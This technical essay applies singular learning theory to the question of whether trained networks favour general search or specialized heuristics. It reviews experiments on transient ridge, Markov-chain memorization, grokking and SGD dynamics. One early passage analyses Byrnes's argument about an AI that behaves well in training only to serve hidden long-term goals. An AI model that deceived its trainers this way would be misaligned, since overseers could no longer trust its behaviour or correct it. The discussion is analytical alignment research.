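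We can quantify the first of these points with the measure from *Searching for Search*, in which picking one solution out of $2^N$ candidates takes $N$ bits. If picking out a good plan takes 100 bits and the system compares 1,000 proposals, the comparison supplies about 10 bits and the proposals supply the other 90. Changing the objective redirects only the 10 bits from the comparison, unless the part that generates proposals also uses the objective. In Wentworth's picture it does, because the search uses the goal to generate its heuristics and subproblems. The hospital planner therefore shows that a network can have a goal slot that controls very little, but not that goal slots are irrelevant in general.

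Both arguments rest on a view that Belrose and Pope call goal reductionism, on which a goal is just a way of describing patterns in behavior. This view can't settle whether a slot exists, because designs A, B and C could behave identically in training and still differ in what happens when someone edits an internal variable.

In the comments on the essay, Steven Byrnes replied that a program that begins "the goal is" and then reads whatever happens to be in memory is shorter than one that spells out a particular goal. If an AI would behave well in training whatever its goal, because it understands that good behavior serves its long-term plans, then training doesn't constrain the parameters in the goal slot. A slot with arbitrary contents is therefore more degenerate than one with the intended goal.

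The saving is real but small in the running example. Freeing one five-number goal code lowers $\lambda$ by 2.5, which multiplies the posterior weight by $10^{15}$ with a million data points. Machinery for working out when to behave well would outweigh the saving if it used more than five effective parameters. Byrnes's argument avoids this by assuming a powerful AI that can already plan and deceive, and Byrnes agrees that without that assumption the same kind of counting is evidence against such abilities. Byrnes also accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story.

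## Loss against degeneracy, and how much data each solution needs to win

The parameter counts for separate circuits, a shared library and a search assumed that all three fit the training data equally well. Usually one solution fits slightly better than another, and a Bayesian learner then has to weigh the difference in loss against the difference in λ. Watanabe's formula for the free energy gives the exchange rate. For a region around a solution $w^*$, it is

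$$F_n = n\,L(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n + \text{smaller terms}$$

where $L$ is the average log loss per data point, in nats. The smaller terms include a multiple of $\log\log n$, which comes from the multiplicity, and constants that depend on the prior and on how narrow the basin is. A region whose free energy is lower by $x$ has $e^x$ times the posterior weight.

The first term grows in proportion to the amount of data, and the second only with its logarithm. With little data, a solution with a low λ can therefore outweigh one that fits better, but with enough data the solution with the lower loss wins, even if the difference is tiny.

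### The crossover

Suppose a general solution has a higher loss than a specialized one, by $\Delta L$, and a lower learning coefficient, by $\Delta\lambda$. If we ignore the smaller terms, their free energies are equal when $n\,\Delta L = \Delta\lambda\log n$, or

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}$$

If the general solution's λ is lower by 100 and its loss is higher by 0.001, the right-hand side is 100,000, and the two solutions have equal posterior weight at about 1.4 million data points. The general solution has more weight below that number, and the specialized one has more above it. If the loss is higher by 0.01 instead, the crossover is at about 117,000. The tenfold larger gap in loss lowers the crossover by a factor of 12 rather than 10, because $\log n$ shrinks along with $n$.

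The posterior switches abruptly from the general solution to the specialized one as data increases. In the first example, the general solution's advantage is largest at 100,000 data points, where it has about $10^{457}$ times the posterior weight of the specialized one. With 10% more data than at the crossover, the specialized solution has about $10^{57}$ times the weight of the general one.

The lead starts to shrink well before the crossover because free energy is the sum of the losses that a Bayesian learner confined to one region would incur by predicting the data points one at a time. Each new point therefore adds about $L + \lambda/n$, the expected loss on that point. At 100,000 data points, the specialized solution's extra λ adds 100/100,000 = 0.001 to its expected loss, which cancels the advantage of its lower $L$. After that, it predicts new data better, but it doesn't make up its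 accumulated deficit until 1.4 million points.

The smaller terms can shift the crossover. If the general solution's basin is ten times narrower along 60 directions, its free energy rises by 138 nats, and the crossover moves from 1.42 million to 1.27 million data points. This shift is modest only because the difference in λ is large. If λ differed by only 10, the same narrowing would cancel the general solution's whole advantage at a million data points.

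### Search against specialized circuitry

The formula gives four possible outcomes for a search and a set of heuristics in the same network:

| | Search has lower λ | Search has higher λ |
|---|---|---|
| **Search has lower loss** | Search wins throughout | Heuristics win first, then search |
| **Search has higher loss** | Search wins first, then heuristics | Heuristics win throughout |

The arguments in the previous section lead to different cells. A search that serves very many kinds of task may have the lower λ, but it will have the higher loss if the network has too little computation to search properly. This is the lower left cell, where more data eventually favors heuristics. If there are few kinds of task and the problems are too novel for any stored heuristic, the upper right cell seems more likely, and more data favors search.

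Nobody knows either sign for a realistic task. In the comparison of three designs, the sign of the difference in λ depended on the number of goals and on invented costs. Measuring that difference would require two solutions in the same architecture, one that uses search and one that doesn't, and nobody has isolated such a pair in a large network.

With the amounts of data used in modern training, small differences in loss matter a great deal. At a trillion data points, a difference of 100 in λ balances a loss difference of only about three billionths of a nat, which is too small to measure. A loss advantage of 0.001 outweighs any difference in λ below about 36 million, or 72 million effective parameters. If each token counts as a data point, a large language model will contain a search because of its low λ only if the search saves an enormous number of parameters or barely reduces accuracy.

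### A general solution that gives way to a specialized one

The best test of the crossover compares two much simpler algorithms. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained networks to infer a linear rule from examples. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers. A training sequence contains 16 examples of one task. Each example has an input of eight random numbers and an output equal to the inner product of the input and the task, plus noise. The network has to predict each output from the examples before it.

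The training sequences use only $M$ different tasks, where $M$ is called the task diversity. The network can exploit this by memorizing the tasks. The ideal memorizing predictor averages the $M$ tasks, giving more weight to those that better fit the examples so far. The general alternative is ridge regression, which estimates the task from the examples alone and shrinks the estimate slightly toward zero.

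In a one-dimensional version, suppose the training tasks are 1 and −1, and the network has seen one example with input 1 and output 0.5. With the noise level that Carroll and colleagues used, the memorizing predictor estimates the task as 0.999, because 1 fits the example far better than −1 does. Ridge regression estimates it as 0.44. The memorizing predictor is nearly right if the true task is 1, but ridge regression is much closer if the true task is 0.5, which was not a training task.

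For any finite $M$, the memorizing predictor has the lower training loss, but its advantage shrinks as $M$ grows. Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps, on about 154 million sequences. They repeated this for values of $M$ from 1 to 32,768, and for an unlimited supply of tasks, always from the same starting weights. They compared each network's outputs with those of both predictors and tested it on new tasks to see which algorithm it used.

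| Task diversity M | During training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Goes straight to memorizing | Memorizing |
| 6 and 8 | Improves slightly on new tasks, then worsens | Memorizing |
| 16 to 128 | Approaches ridge regression, then leaves it | Memorizing |
| 182 and 256 | Approaches ridge regression, then partly leaves it | In between |
| 362 and above | Approaches ridge regression and stays near it | Ridge regression |

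The researchers call the temporary use of the general solution transient ridge. Performance on new tasks peaked after 2,570 steps for $M = 16$ and after 14,700 for $M = 128$. They trained the networks without weight decay, so its preference for small weights cannot explain why the networks approached the general solution first.

Their explanation uses two of the four combinations of loss and λ. When $M$ is very small, storing the tasks takes few parameters, so the memorizing solution has both the lower loss and the lower λ and wins throughout. At intermediate $M$, it has the lower loss but the higher λ, so ridge regression wins first and the memorizing solution wins later. At high $M$, the memorizing solution's loss is only slightly lower and its λ is much higher, so training ends before it would overtake ridge regression.

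Estimates of λ for the fully trained networks partly support this. The memorizing networks' λ rose with $M$ and passed that of ridge regression at about the diversity where the transient behavior began. Above the threshold, the estimates settled at the value for ridge regression. The gap in measured loss between the two predictors closed as $M$ grew, as expected.

Ridge regression is a general algorithm, but it doesn't search over plans. Like the matrix in the previous section that turned goals into control settings, it computes its answer from a formula without comparing candidates. The memorizing predictor is closer to a search, because it scores a list of candidate tasks. These experiments therefore show how a general solution can compete with a specialized one, but they don't show whether a planner would have a lower λ than heuristics.

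### Where the explanation does not fit

The estimated λ of the memorizing networks unexpectedly stopped rising once $M$ exceeded 32. Each task consists of eight numbers, so if every stored number were an effective parameter, contributing 1/2 to λ, going from 32 tasks to 128 would raise λ by 384. Carroll and colleagues suggest that λ levels off because the trained networks don't fully memorize the tasks.

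Another possibility is that the plateau in λ comes from the measurement instead of the networks. The sampling estimator used $n\beta = 30$, which its usual formula would give for only about 150 data points, so it describes the networks at a very coarse loss scale. Damage to one stored task affects only one sequence in $M$. Once $M$ is well above 30, even ruining a task raises the average loss too little to affect the sampling much, so further tasks would add little to the estimate.

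A bigger problem is that networks with $M$ of 362 or more stayed near ridge regression. The memorizing predictor has a lower loss at every finite $M$, so the formula implies that it should always win eventually. Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons why it might not:

- The network may be too small to store so many tasks accurately, in which case the memorizing solution it can actually reach has no advantage in loss. Smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds, which fits this explanation.
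- Training may have been too short. But for $M$ between 362 and 724, performance on new tasks peaked between steps 28,300 and 39,900, which left more than 100,000 steps in which to switch.
- Networks may lose the ability to change. Estimates of λ fell in all the networks late in training, and in earlier work on a similar network the same researchers and two colleagues had found many weights collapsing to zero at that stage.
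- Gradient training may simply not follow the Bayesian formula.

Their evidence doesn't settle which of these is right. They also have no value of λ for the memorizing solution at high $M$, where the formula most needs one, because the networks never reached that solution.

### Explanations that do not use λ

Other researchers explain the same transition without the learning coefficient. The closest rival is a Bayesian account by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the memorizing and general predictors, and they give the logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing after $N$ training steps as

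$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - C$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss, and $C$ is its extra complexity. They estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs and raising the compressed size to a power $\beta$. They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the trained networks.

Unlike in Watanabe's formula, the complexity penalty here is fixed from the start instead of growing with $\log n$, and evidence grows more slowly than the number of training steps. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling $C/\Delta L$ would quadruple the time to the crossover, whereas doubling $\Delta\lambda/\Delta L$ in the first example above only moves the crossover from 1.4 million data points to 3.0 million. Wurgaft and colleagues did find that the time until a network switches away from the general solution grows faster than linearly with task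 diversity.

With three fitted numbers for each type of task, Wurgaft and colleagues' model predicted the outputs of transformers very well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 for linear regression. The λ explanation has not passed a test this demanding. But compressed code length measures program length, and a short program need not have a low λ. The fitted penalty also fell as the networks became wider, although the two programs stayed the same. So the relevant kind of complexity depends on the architecture, as λ does, and Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that such measures could improve their model.

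They also saw transformers drift slowly toward memorizing, even at high task diversity. Some networks that seem to have settled on ridge regression, the general solution, may therefore be leaving it too slowly to notice.

### A race between circuits

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) tested whether the speed of learning decides which solution wins. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The network can generalize by counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, or it can recognize which chain produced the sequence and recall that chain's stored probabilities.

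With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorized without ever forming the full general circuit. With more, they formed the circuit first and later switched to memorizing, up to an estimated threshold of about 7,000 chains. Above that threshold, they should never memorize.

The first threshold depends on how fast each circuit learns. When two circuits contribute to a prediction, the one that is already more accurate gains influence, which weakens the training signal to the other. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold.

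The slowing experiment is strong evidence against a purely Bayesian explanation of this threshold. It changed the gradients but not how the network's output depends on its parameters, so every solution kept its loss and its λ, yet the threshold still moved. The other experiment gave the network extra information, which could have changed both. Runs with 94 chains that differed only in their random seed also split into two groups, one that formed the general circuit early and one that had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

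The upper threshold fits the free energy formula better. Gibson and colleagues attribute it to limited capacity, mainly in the part of the network that turns a recognized chain into predictions. In a simplified model, removing one layer from that part lowered the threshold tenfold. If a network cannot store the chains accurately enough to achieve a lower loss than the general solution, the formula does not predict a switch to memorization. The threshold of 7,000 chains is an extrapolation. The wait before memorization grew roughly as the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so it would be 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500.

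### A model with exact data requirements

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives how much data each solution needs when the documents are even simpler. Each document has one of $D$ topics. A topic assigns a probability to each of the $K$ words in the vocabulary, and the document's words are drawn independently according to those probabilities. The general predictor counts how often each word has appeared in the document so far, adds one to each count, and converts the counts to probabilities. The specialized predictor infers the topic and uses the probabilities it has stored for that topic.

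With $n$ training words in total, learning the topics leaves an expected excess loss of

$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2n}$$

This is the $\lambda/n$ from the free energy formula, for a model with $D(K-1)$ effective parameters. With 512 topics and 32 words, $\lambda$ is 7,936. The general rule belongs to a family with only $K^2 = 1{,}024$ parameters, so its $\lambda$ is at most 512, regardless of the number of topics.

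The general rule therefore becomes available after an amount of data that doesn't depend on the number of topics, while the specialized rule needs roughly $DK$ words. In the example, that is 16,384 words, or 128 documents of 128 words each. Doubling the number of topics doubles this figure and lengthens the period in which the general rule is ahead. One-layer transformers followed both predictions, which had no fitted parameters.

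The specialized predictor becomes better on new data at $DK$ data points, with no factor of $\log n$. In the earlier example, this happened at 100,000 data points instead of 1.4 million. Cagnetta and Christensen stopped training each network when its loss on held-out documents from the training topics was lowest, which selects for current accuracy. Their experiments support the trade between parameters and loss but don't test Watanabe's crossover.

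They agree with the formula that the general solution must eventually lose to the specialized one as the data grow, unless something such as limited capacity or early stopping constrains the learner. They also object to the word "memorizing", because the specialized predictor stores the topics rather than the training documents and works well on new documents about known topics. Likewise, the regression networks handle new sequences as long as the task is familiar. The specialized solution is therefore a better analogy for a set of heuristics than a lookup table would be.

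### One solution learned in stages

All these explanations assume two distinct solutions. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue that in linear regression the general solution is an unfinished version of the memorizing one. They studied kernel regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed functions without learning new features. This method learns the simple terms of the memorizing solution first.

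The main general term multiplies each earlier input by its output, adds up the results and takes the inner product of the sum with the new input. This term is a polynomial of degree three, and it already works on new tasks. Later terms multiply several such sums together and depend on finer statistics of the particular training tasks. Learning them improves the training loss but harms performance on new tasks.

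On this view, the number of tasks matters mainly because a larger random sample of tasks looks more like the smooth distribution it came from. Turnbull and Simon tested this in 12-layer transformers with 256 training tasks. They varied the tasks' excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a Gaussian's. Reducing it to 30% of its usual value delayed memorization, and a network trained on tasks with no excess kurtosis kept generalizing throughout training. Every run used the same number of tasks, so task diversity alone can't explain the difference.

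The cubic term only roughly matches the general solution. With 16 examples and eight dimensions, as in these transformers, it captures $16/(16+8+1)$, or 64%, of that solution. The experiments suggest that the picture of two competing basins may be too simple. The free energy formula could still apply to each stage, since each new term would add effective parameters and reduce the loss. Lower kurtosis would make the next term less useful and so delay it.

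If the general solution is only a stage on the way to the specialized one, transient ridge is a poor model for search. A search over plans is not obviously a stage on the way to a collection of heuristics, and a network would probably have to build separate machinery for search.

### Grokking

Grokking is a change in the opposite direction. A network fits its training data early but does badly on new examples, then suddenly generalizes much later. The early and late solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly, so their loss terms nearly cancel and the formula favors the one with the lower λ.

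The smaller terms could create a crossover even at equal loss, if the general solution had the lower λ but a much narrower basin. That still wouldn't explain the delay, because the amount of data is fixed during grokking, so the same solution has the higher posterior probability throughout. The formula can at most predict which solution the network should end up at.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) therefore treat which solution is preferred and when the network reaches it as separate questions. They propose that grokking is a move from a memorizing basin with a higher λ to a generalizing basin with a lower λ. To support this, they derive exact values of λ for a network that learns addition modulo a prime $p$. The network has one hidden layer of $K$ neurons, each of which squares its input.

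For the memorizing solution, they treat the hidden layer's weights as frozen and find that λ lies between $p(2p-1)/2$ and $pK/2$. For the general solution they get $K(3p-1)/2$. Their main experiment used $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, which gives:

| Solution | λ |
|---|---|
| Memorizing, lower bound | 2,782.5 |
| Memorizing, upper bound | 27,136 |
| General, all neurons in use | 80,896 |

The general solution therefore has the higher λ, the opposite of what the proposal needs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the figure for the memorizing solution leaves out two thirds of the parameters. In the real network, the hidden weights can also change, and they add to λ if changing them alters the outputs on the training data. The figure for the general solution amounts to 161,792 effective parameters out of 162,816, so the only freedom it includes is the generic rescaling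 of each neuron.

Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may effectively use fewer than $K$ neurons, and they replace $K$ with that smaller number. The general solution's λ then falls below the upper bound for the memorizing solution if at most 343 neurons are in use, and below the lower bound if at most 35 are. But this leaves out the idle neurons, which can also add to λ. By the product rule, an idle neuron of this type can add as much as $p/2 = 26.5$, a third of what a working one adds, although idle neurons can partly cancel one another's effects. The exact values therefore don't establish that the general solution has the lower λ.

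The measurements are more favorable. Over 100 training runs, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as the network began to generalize, while accuracy on the training data hardly changed. The estimates used only training data, so they didn't depend on performance on new examples. These runs included a little weight decay, which could have pushed the networks toward the general solution for other reasons.

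In further experiments, the final λ grew in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, even though networks of every width learned to generalize. Cullen and colleagues infer that a wide network is more than a small solution with spare neurons. Idle neurons could also make λ grow with width in this architecture, so the inference depends on the slope as well as the trend. Either way, the result is a problem for the argument from reuse, which implies that a network with an efficient general algorithm will leave its surplus parameters free.

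A solution that generalizes doesn't always have the lower λ. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, mentions an unpublished comparison on a wave-fitting problem in which a wide ReLU network that memorized had a lower λ than a compact model that generalized. This shows that a large network can memorize with many free directions, but because the two architectures differed, it doesn't show which solution would win in a single network.

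Lakkapragada also tested whether free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked. Their grokking times varied with the change in free energy in the expected direction, but the fit was poor. A repeat with toy models of superposition was inconclusive because the direction of the relation depended on how the analysis detected transitions. The idea comes from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states. The free energies of the two states don't give that height, and Lakkapragada leaves estimating it to future work.

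The result can also depend on settings that aren't in the formula. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) describes networks that learned addition modulo 127 from 3,225 of the 16,129 possible examples. The networks reached general solutions with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, and memorizing ones with 0.005. The data and architecture were the same in each case, so the available solutions had the same losses and learning coefficients, and the learning rate determined which one the network reached.

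## Whether gradient training follows the learning coefficient

The learning rate determined which solution the networks learning addition modulo 127 reached, but a Bayesian posterior has no learning rate. The case for search therefore depends on a premise about training itself, namely that among solutions with similar loss, gradient descent ends more often in those with a lower λ. Losses are similar in this sense if their difference, multiplied by $n$, is small compared with $\Delta\lambda\log n$.

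How strong this preference is matters as much as whether it exists. If training sampled from the posterior, a λ lower by 10 would give odds of $10^{60}$ with a million data points, and hardly anything else about training could matter. A preference of two to one would also satisfy the premise, but a different learning rate or a circuit that happens to learn faster could easily reverse it. The arguments from modules and reuse would lose most of their force if the preference were that weak.

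Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small random batches of data. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other optimizers as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. This makes it more plausible that gradient training follows the learning coefficient, but an approximation can be good enough to train a network and still not favor the same basin as the exact Bayesian update.

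### When gradient descent resembles sampling

The simplest link between gradient training and the learning coefficient is Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added equally in every direction. Given unlimited time, it visits each parameter setting in proportion to its posterior weight. The amount of noise determines how strongly that weight favors low loss.

SGD has its own noise because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Cullen and colleagues list conditions under which this noise makes SGD sample a posterior: small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and noise that changes slowly across parameter space. For a given dataset, the posterior's temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so doubling the learning rate doubles the temperature and makes the loss scale coarser. Gradient descent on the full dataset has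 a temperature of zero.

Batch noise is a poor substitute for Langevin noise along free directions, which is where the argument needs noise. Moving along a free direction doesn't change the output on any example, so the gradient along it is zero in every batch, and batch noise doesn't push the network that way. If the loss is squared error and the network fits every example exactly, all the gradients are zero and SGD stops at the first exact fit it reaches. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes a similar problem with the order of limits. With any amount of Langevin noise, a network given unlimited time reaches the posterior, but without noise it can stay in one place forever.

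*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) comes closest to proving the premise. It covers how Langevin dynamics moves among settings that already have zero loss. For example, the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ from the first section is zero on two crossing lines, with λ equal to 1/2 on the line $w_1=0$ and 1/4 on $w_2=0$. According to Larsson's heuristic formulas, a network that starts on the first line drifts toward the crossing at a rate proportional to $1/|w_2|$, then moves onto the second line and never goes back.

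The drift happens because noise keeps pushing $w_1$ slightly away from zero. This raises the loss, and gradient descent lowers it again partly by shrinking $w_2$, which moves the network to a wider part of the valley. In general, Larsson finds a pull from regions with higher λ toward regions with lower λ, and the pull grows without limit near the regions with lower λ.

Larsson derives a limiting motion that follows the learning coefficient for an idealized learner, but doesn't prove that the dynamics converge to it. The derivation assumes that the noise is equal in all directions and that the loss is analytic, which rules out ReLU networks. Most importantly for search, the network moves only through connected parameter settings with zero loss. Settings that implement search and settings that implement a set of heuristics may well lie in separate zero-loss regions, and the result doesn't show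 how training could move a network from one to the other.

Larsson also describes a 2022 proof by Li and colleagues that SGD favors minima with small curvature. The proof assumes that the zero-loss parameter settings form a smooth surface, with nonzero curvature in every direction off it. λ is the same everywhere on such a surface, so SGD's preference there is for wide basins rather than a low λ. *Almost Bayesian* models late training as diffusion through a porous material. It concludes that, with reasonable training settings, SGD settles locally into a version of the posterior that accounts for which parameters SGD can reach. If that is right, training may follow the learning coefficient within a region but not between regions.

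### Small weights or few effective parameters

In the comments on johnswentworth's post, Vendrov argued that training is biased toward small weights, and Bushnaq replied that this may be much the same as a bias toward broad basins. Vendrov cited an experiment in which weight decay slowly replaced memorization with a general algorithm.

A weight penalty acts like a Bayesian prior that favors small weights, so we can combine both accounts in one free energy. Take the two solutions compared earlier, one with 100 weights of 0.1 and the other with four weights of 1 and 96 free weights. Suppose that moving a constrained weight by $\delta$ raises the loss by $\delta^2$, and that the penalty adds 0.0001 times the sum of squared weights to the average loss. The penalty is then 0.0003 nats per data point lower for the solution with small weights.

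The compact solution has 96 free weights, but the penalty now confines them as well. With plenty of data, each can vary over a range about 100 times as wide as a constrained weight's, which contributes $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. Together they contribute 442 nats, and this total stops growing as more data is added. The other solution's advantage keeps growing and overtakes it at about 1.5 million data points.

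So a penalty of fixed strength relative to the average loss eventually outweighs λ, and Vendrov is right about which pressure is stronger in this example. If the penalty's total strength stays fixed as the data grow, as with an ordinary prior, the compact solution remains favored. Larsson's theory treats weight decay as this kind of fixed total penalty, so λ still determines where the network drifts. Small weights can't be the whole explanation for general solutions, because the regression networks that approached ridge regression before memorizing had no weight decay.

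### Skalse's criticism

Even if training did prefer a low λ, the networks it found might not be simple or general. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory cannot explain why neural networks generalize, because it leaves out how parameters map to functions. The example is a learner with 15 parameters that represents polynomials:

$$f(x) = \theta_1 + \theta_2\theta_3\,x + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6\,x^2 + \theta_7\cdots\theta_{10}\,x^3 + \theta_{11}\cdots\theta_{15}\,x^4$$

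Skalse says that, given only the data point (1, 1), the learner will prefer $x^4$ to simpler functions that fit equally well, because more directions around $x^4$ leave the function unchanged.

The arithmetic doesn't support this. If the data are varied enough to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ. A product that must equal 1 fixes one combination of its parameters, which gives a λ of 1/2, and a product that must equal 0 gives a crossing loss, which has the same λ. Every polynomial in the family therefore has λ = 5/2. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant 1 and 7 for $x^4$, which slightly favors the constant. With only the one data point, λ is 1/2 for every solution.

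Skalse's general point holds despite the slip. The more complicated function has the lower λ in the model that Lau and colleagues built from an identity function and a lookup table. So some further fact about neural networks is needed to connect a low λ with simplicity.

Murfet agreed with much of this and separated two questions. One is how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, which Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering. The other is why neural networks in particular do so on real data, which it doesn't yet answer. The theory does reduce the second question to a narrower one, because it gives the expected error on new data as

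$$L_0 + \frac{\lambda + \nu}{n}$$

where $L_0$ is roughly the loss of the solution and $\nu$ is the singular fluctuation, another quantity from Watanabe's theory. One then has to explain why networks reach low values of all three. Skalse accepted that this reduction is not trivial but thought that studying the map from parameters to functions would get further.

Murfet also objected to treating λ as a faulty measure of program length. λ measures what it takes to refine parameters that are already nearly right, and Murfet expects this to be related to program length but not identical to it. In the same discussion, another commenter suggested why λ and program length might agree in neural networks. If a network with three neurons generated the data, a network with four can fit it with one neuron to spare, and the spare neuron adds free directions. Skalse replied that this helps only if the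 world resembles a small neural network.

The missing premise is that gradient descent behaves like Bayesian sampling. Skalse, the critic, thinks the two are quite similar empirically, and relies on that similarity in an alternative explanation, in which simple functions occupy exponentially more of parameter space. Murfet, the theorist, suspects that the difference is bigger. A third participant thought many people underestimate the difference, since networks that could learn modular addition properly sometimes memorize instead.

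Skalse answered that memorizing solutions also have some posterior weight, so one should ask whether they appear more often than the theory predicts. This is a good but demanding test because, with 1,000 examples and equal losses, a solution whose λ is higher by 10 should appear about once in $10^{30}$ runs. Only 168 of Lakkapragada's 500 networks grokked, but the others may have needed more time, so the test must count only runs that have settled.

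### Architectures that prefer a particular complexity

A related argument starts from networks with random weights. They tend to compute functions of a characteristic complexity that depends on the architecture, and the bias toward simple functions is weaker with tanh than with ReLU. The argument holds that a network generalizes well when this characteristic complexity matches that of the task. This would make learned optimizers, meaning search algorithms that training produces inside a network, less likely to arise, because an optimizer is unlikely to match the complexity of data unrelated to optimization.

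Defenders of the simplicity argument reply that it doesn't matter whether the preference comes from the architecture or the training procedure, since either could select an optimizer. They add that the training data probably take far more bits to describe than many optimizers do. Even if networks matched the complexity of their data, we would therefore have no reason to expect them to avoid search.

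Random networks are also the wrong sample, because they haven't been fitted to any data. Suppose one simple function takes up 1% of parameter space, and 1,000 functions of medium complexity take up 0.05% each. A random network is then 50 times as likely to compute some medium function as the simple one. But if the data rule out everything except the simple function and one medium function, the simple one has 20 times the volume of the other. The experiments on random networks do show that the size of any simplicity preference depends on the architecture, so a result about λ for one architecture may not carry over to another.

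### Training runs in the toy model of superposition

The best direct comparison between the posterior and SGD comes from the toy model in which stored features form polygons. Chen and colleagues calculated that the posterior should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 data points, and in their samples the switch happened between 600 and 700. They then ran SGD 400 times on 1,000 data points, starting each run from a sample of the posterior at 100 data points. The runs paused at loss values that matched the polygons and their variants, so SGD paused near many of the configurations where the posterior concentrates.

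SGD and the posterior did not move between these solutions in the same way. Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, although they allow that it may happen rarely. They did see it go from the pentagon to a variant with a positive sixth bias, which has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss. With 1,000 data points and equal constants, the hexagon has about 900 times the posterior weight of that variant. A barrier between the pentagon and the hexagon could easily explain why SGD doesn't reach the hexagon.

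Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link. Under their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some amount of data. The posterior may also make moves that training never makes, so the hypothesis doesn't imply that training will find the most degenerate solution. The evidence is also limited, because the 400 runs began from samples of the posterior and a separate set began near a four-sided arrangement to make transitions easier to see. Training from ordinary random starts might lead to different solutions.

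### Stages of training and separate heads

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimated λ during ordinary training of a language model with about 3 million parameters and a regression transformer with about 50,000. They divided training into stages wherever the λ curve leveled off, which gave five stages for each network. Most stages coincided with a change visible in other measurements. The language model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common short phrases. Over the next two stages it built the induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it.

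In most of these stages the loss fell and λ rose, as the free energy formula allows when data accumulate. The premise about equal loss requires stages in which λ falls without a change in loss. λ did fall in some stages, in the language model between steps 6,500 and 8,500 and in the regression network between steps 40,000 and 320,000. As λ fell in the regression network, many of its normalization weights went to zero, which left the output insensitive to many other parameters.

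That looks as if training is finding free directions, but the regression network was also still improving on typical inputs, so the lower loss could have caused the change. Hoogland and colleagues consider the falls in λ unexplained and leave to future work whether degeneracy causes any of these developments.

Estimates of λ for individual attention heads bear more directly on general and specialized circuits. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) made such estimates in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* by letting one head's weights vary and holding the rest of the network fixed. In a two-layer language model, clustering the heads by how their coefficients changed over training produced groups that matched the heads' types. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower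 coefficients than heads that had memorized many phrases. Among the memorizing heads, the coefficient rose with the number of phrases.

Changing the data as well as the weights distinguished two induction heads that had nearly identical coefficients on ordinary text. One had a much higher coefficient than the other on computer code. Removing each head in turn confirmed that the head with the higher coefficient contributed more to predicting punctuation and other syntax.

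This is encouraging for the argument from reuse, because a head that applies one rule everywhere needs fewer effective parameters than a head that stores a list. But the heads do different jobs in the same network. To support the premise, one would need evidence that when there are two ways of doing the same job, training tends to find the one with the lower coefficient. Holding everything else fixed also means that the measurement misses any freedom a head shares with other parts, such as doubling one weight and halving the next.

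### How far to trust the estimates

Early checks of the estimator outside very small models went well. In 2023, estimates for networks that had learned addition modulo a prime $p$ grew in proportion to $p$ and came within a factor of two of the theoretical value. For networks that had to memorize a random table, the estimates grew roughly as $p^2$. The estimates could therefore be used to distinguish a general solution from a memorized one with only training data, although the two kinds of network were trained on different tasks.

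A 2026 test with the toy model of superposition was less favorable. Only about a quarter of 20 runs with different random seeds showed a clean jump in the number of dimensions the network used. When a clean jump occurred, the estimated λ was higher there than at random points in the same run. But λ changed about three times as much over training in a setting where no jump occurs as in the standard setting, so a change in λ is not enough to show that a circuit is forming.

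Measurements taken during training have a further problem, because the network is usually still on a slope and not at a minimum. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) analyses a slope with no curvature. The usual estimate, which compares the average loss nearby with the loss at the checkpoint, is negative there, and an alternative based on how much the loss varies is positive by the same amount. Both depend on how far the sampler is allowed to move, so neither is measuring degeneracy.

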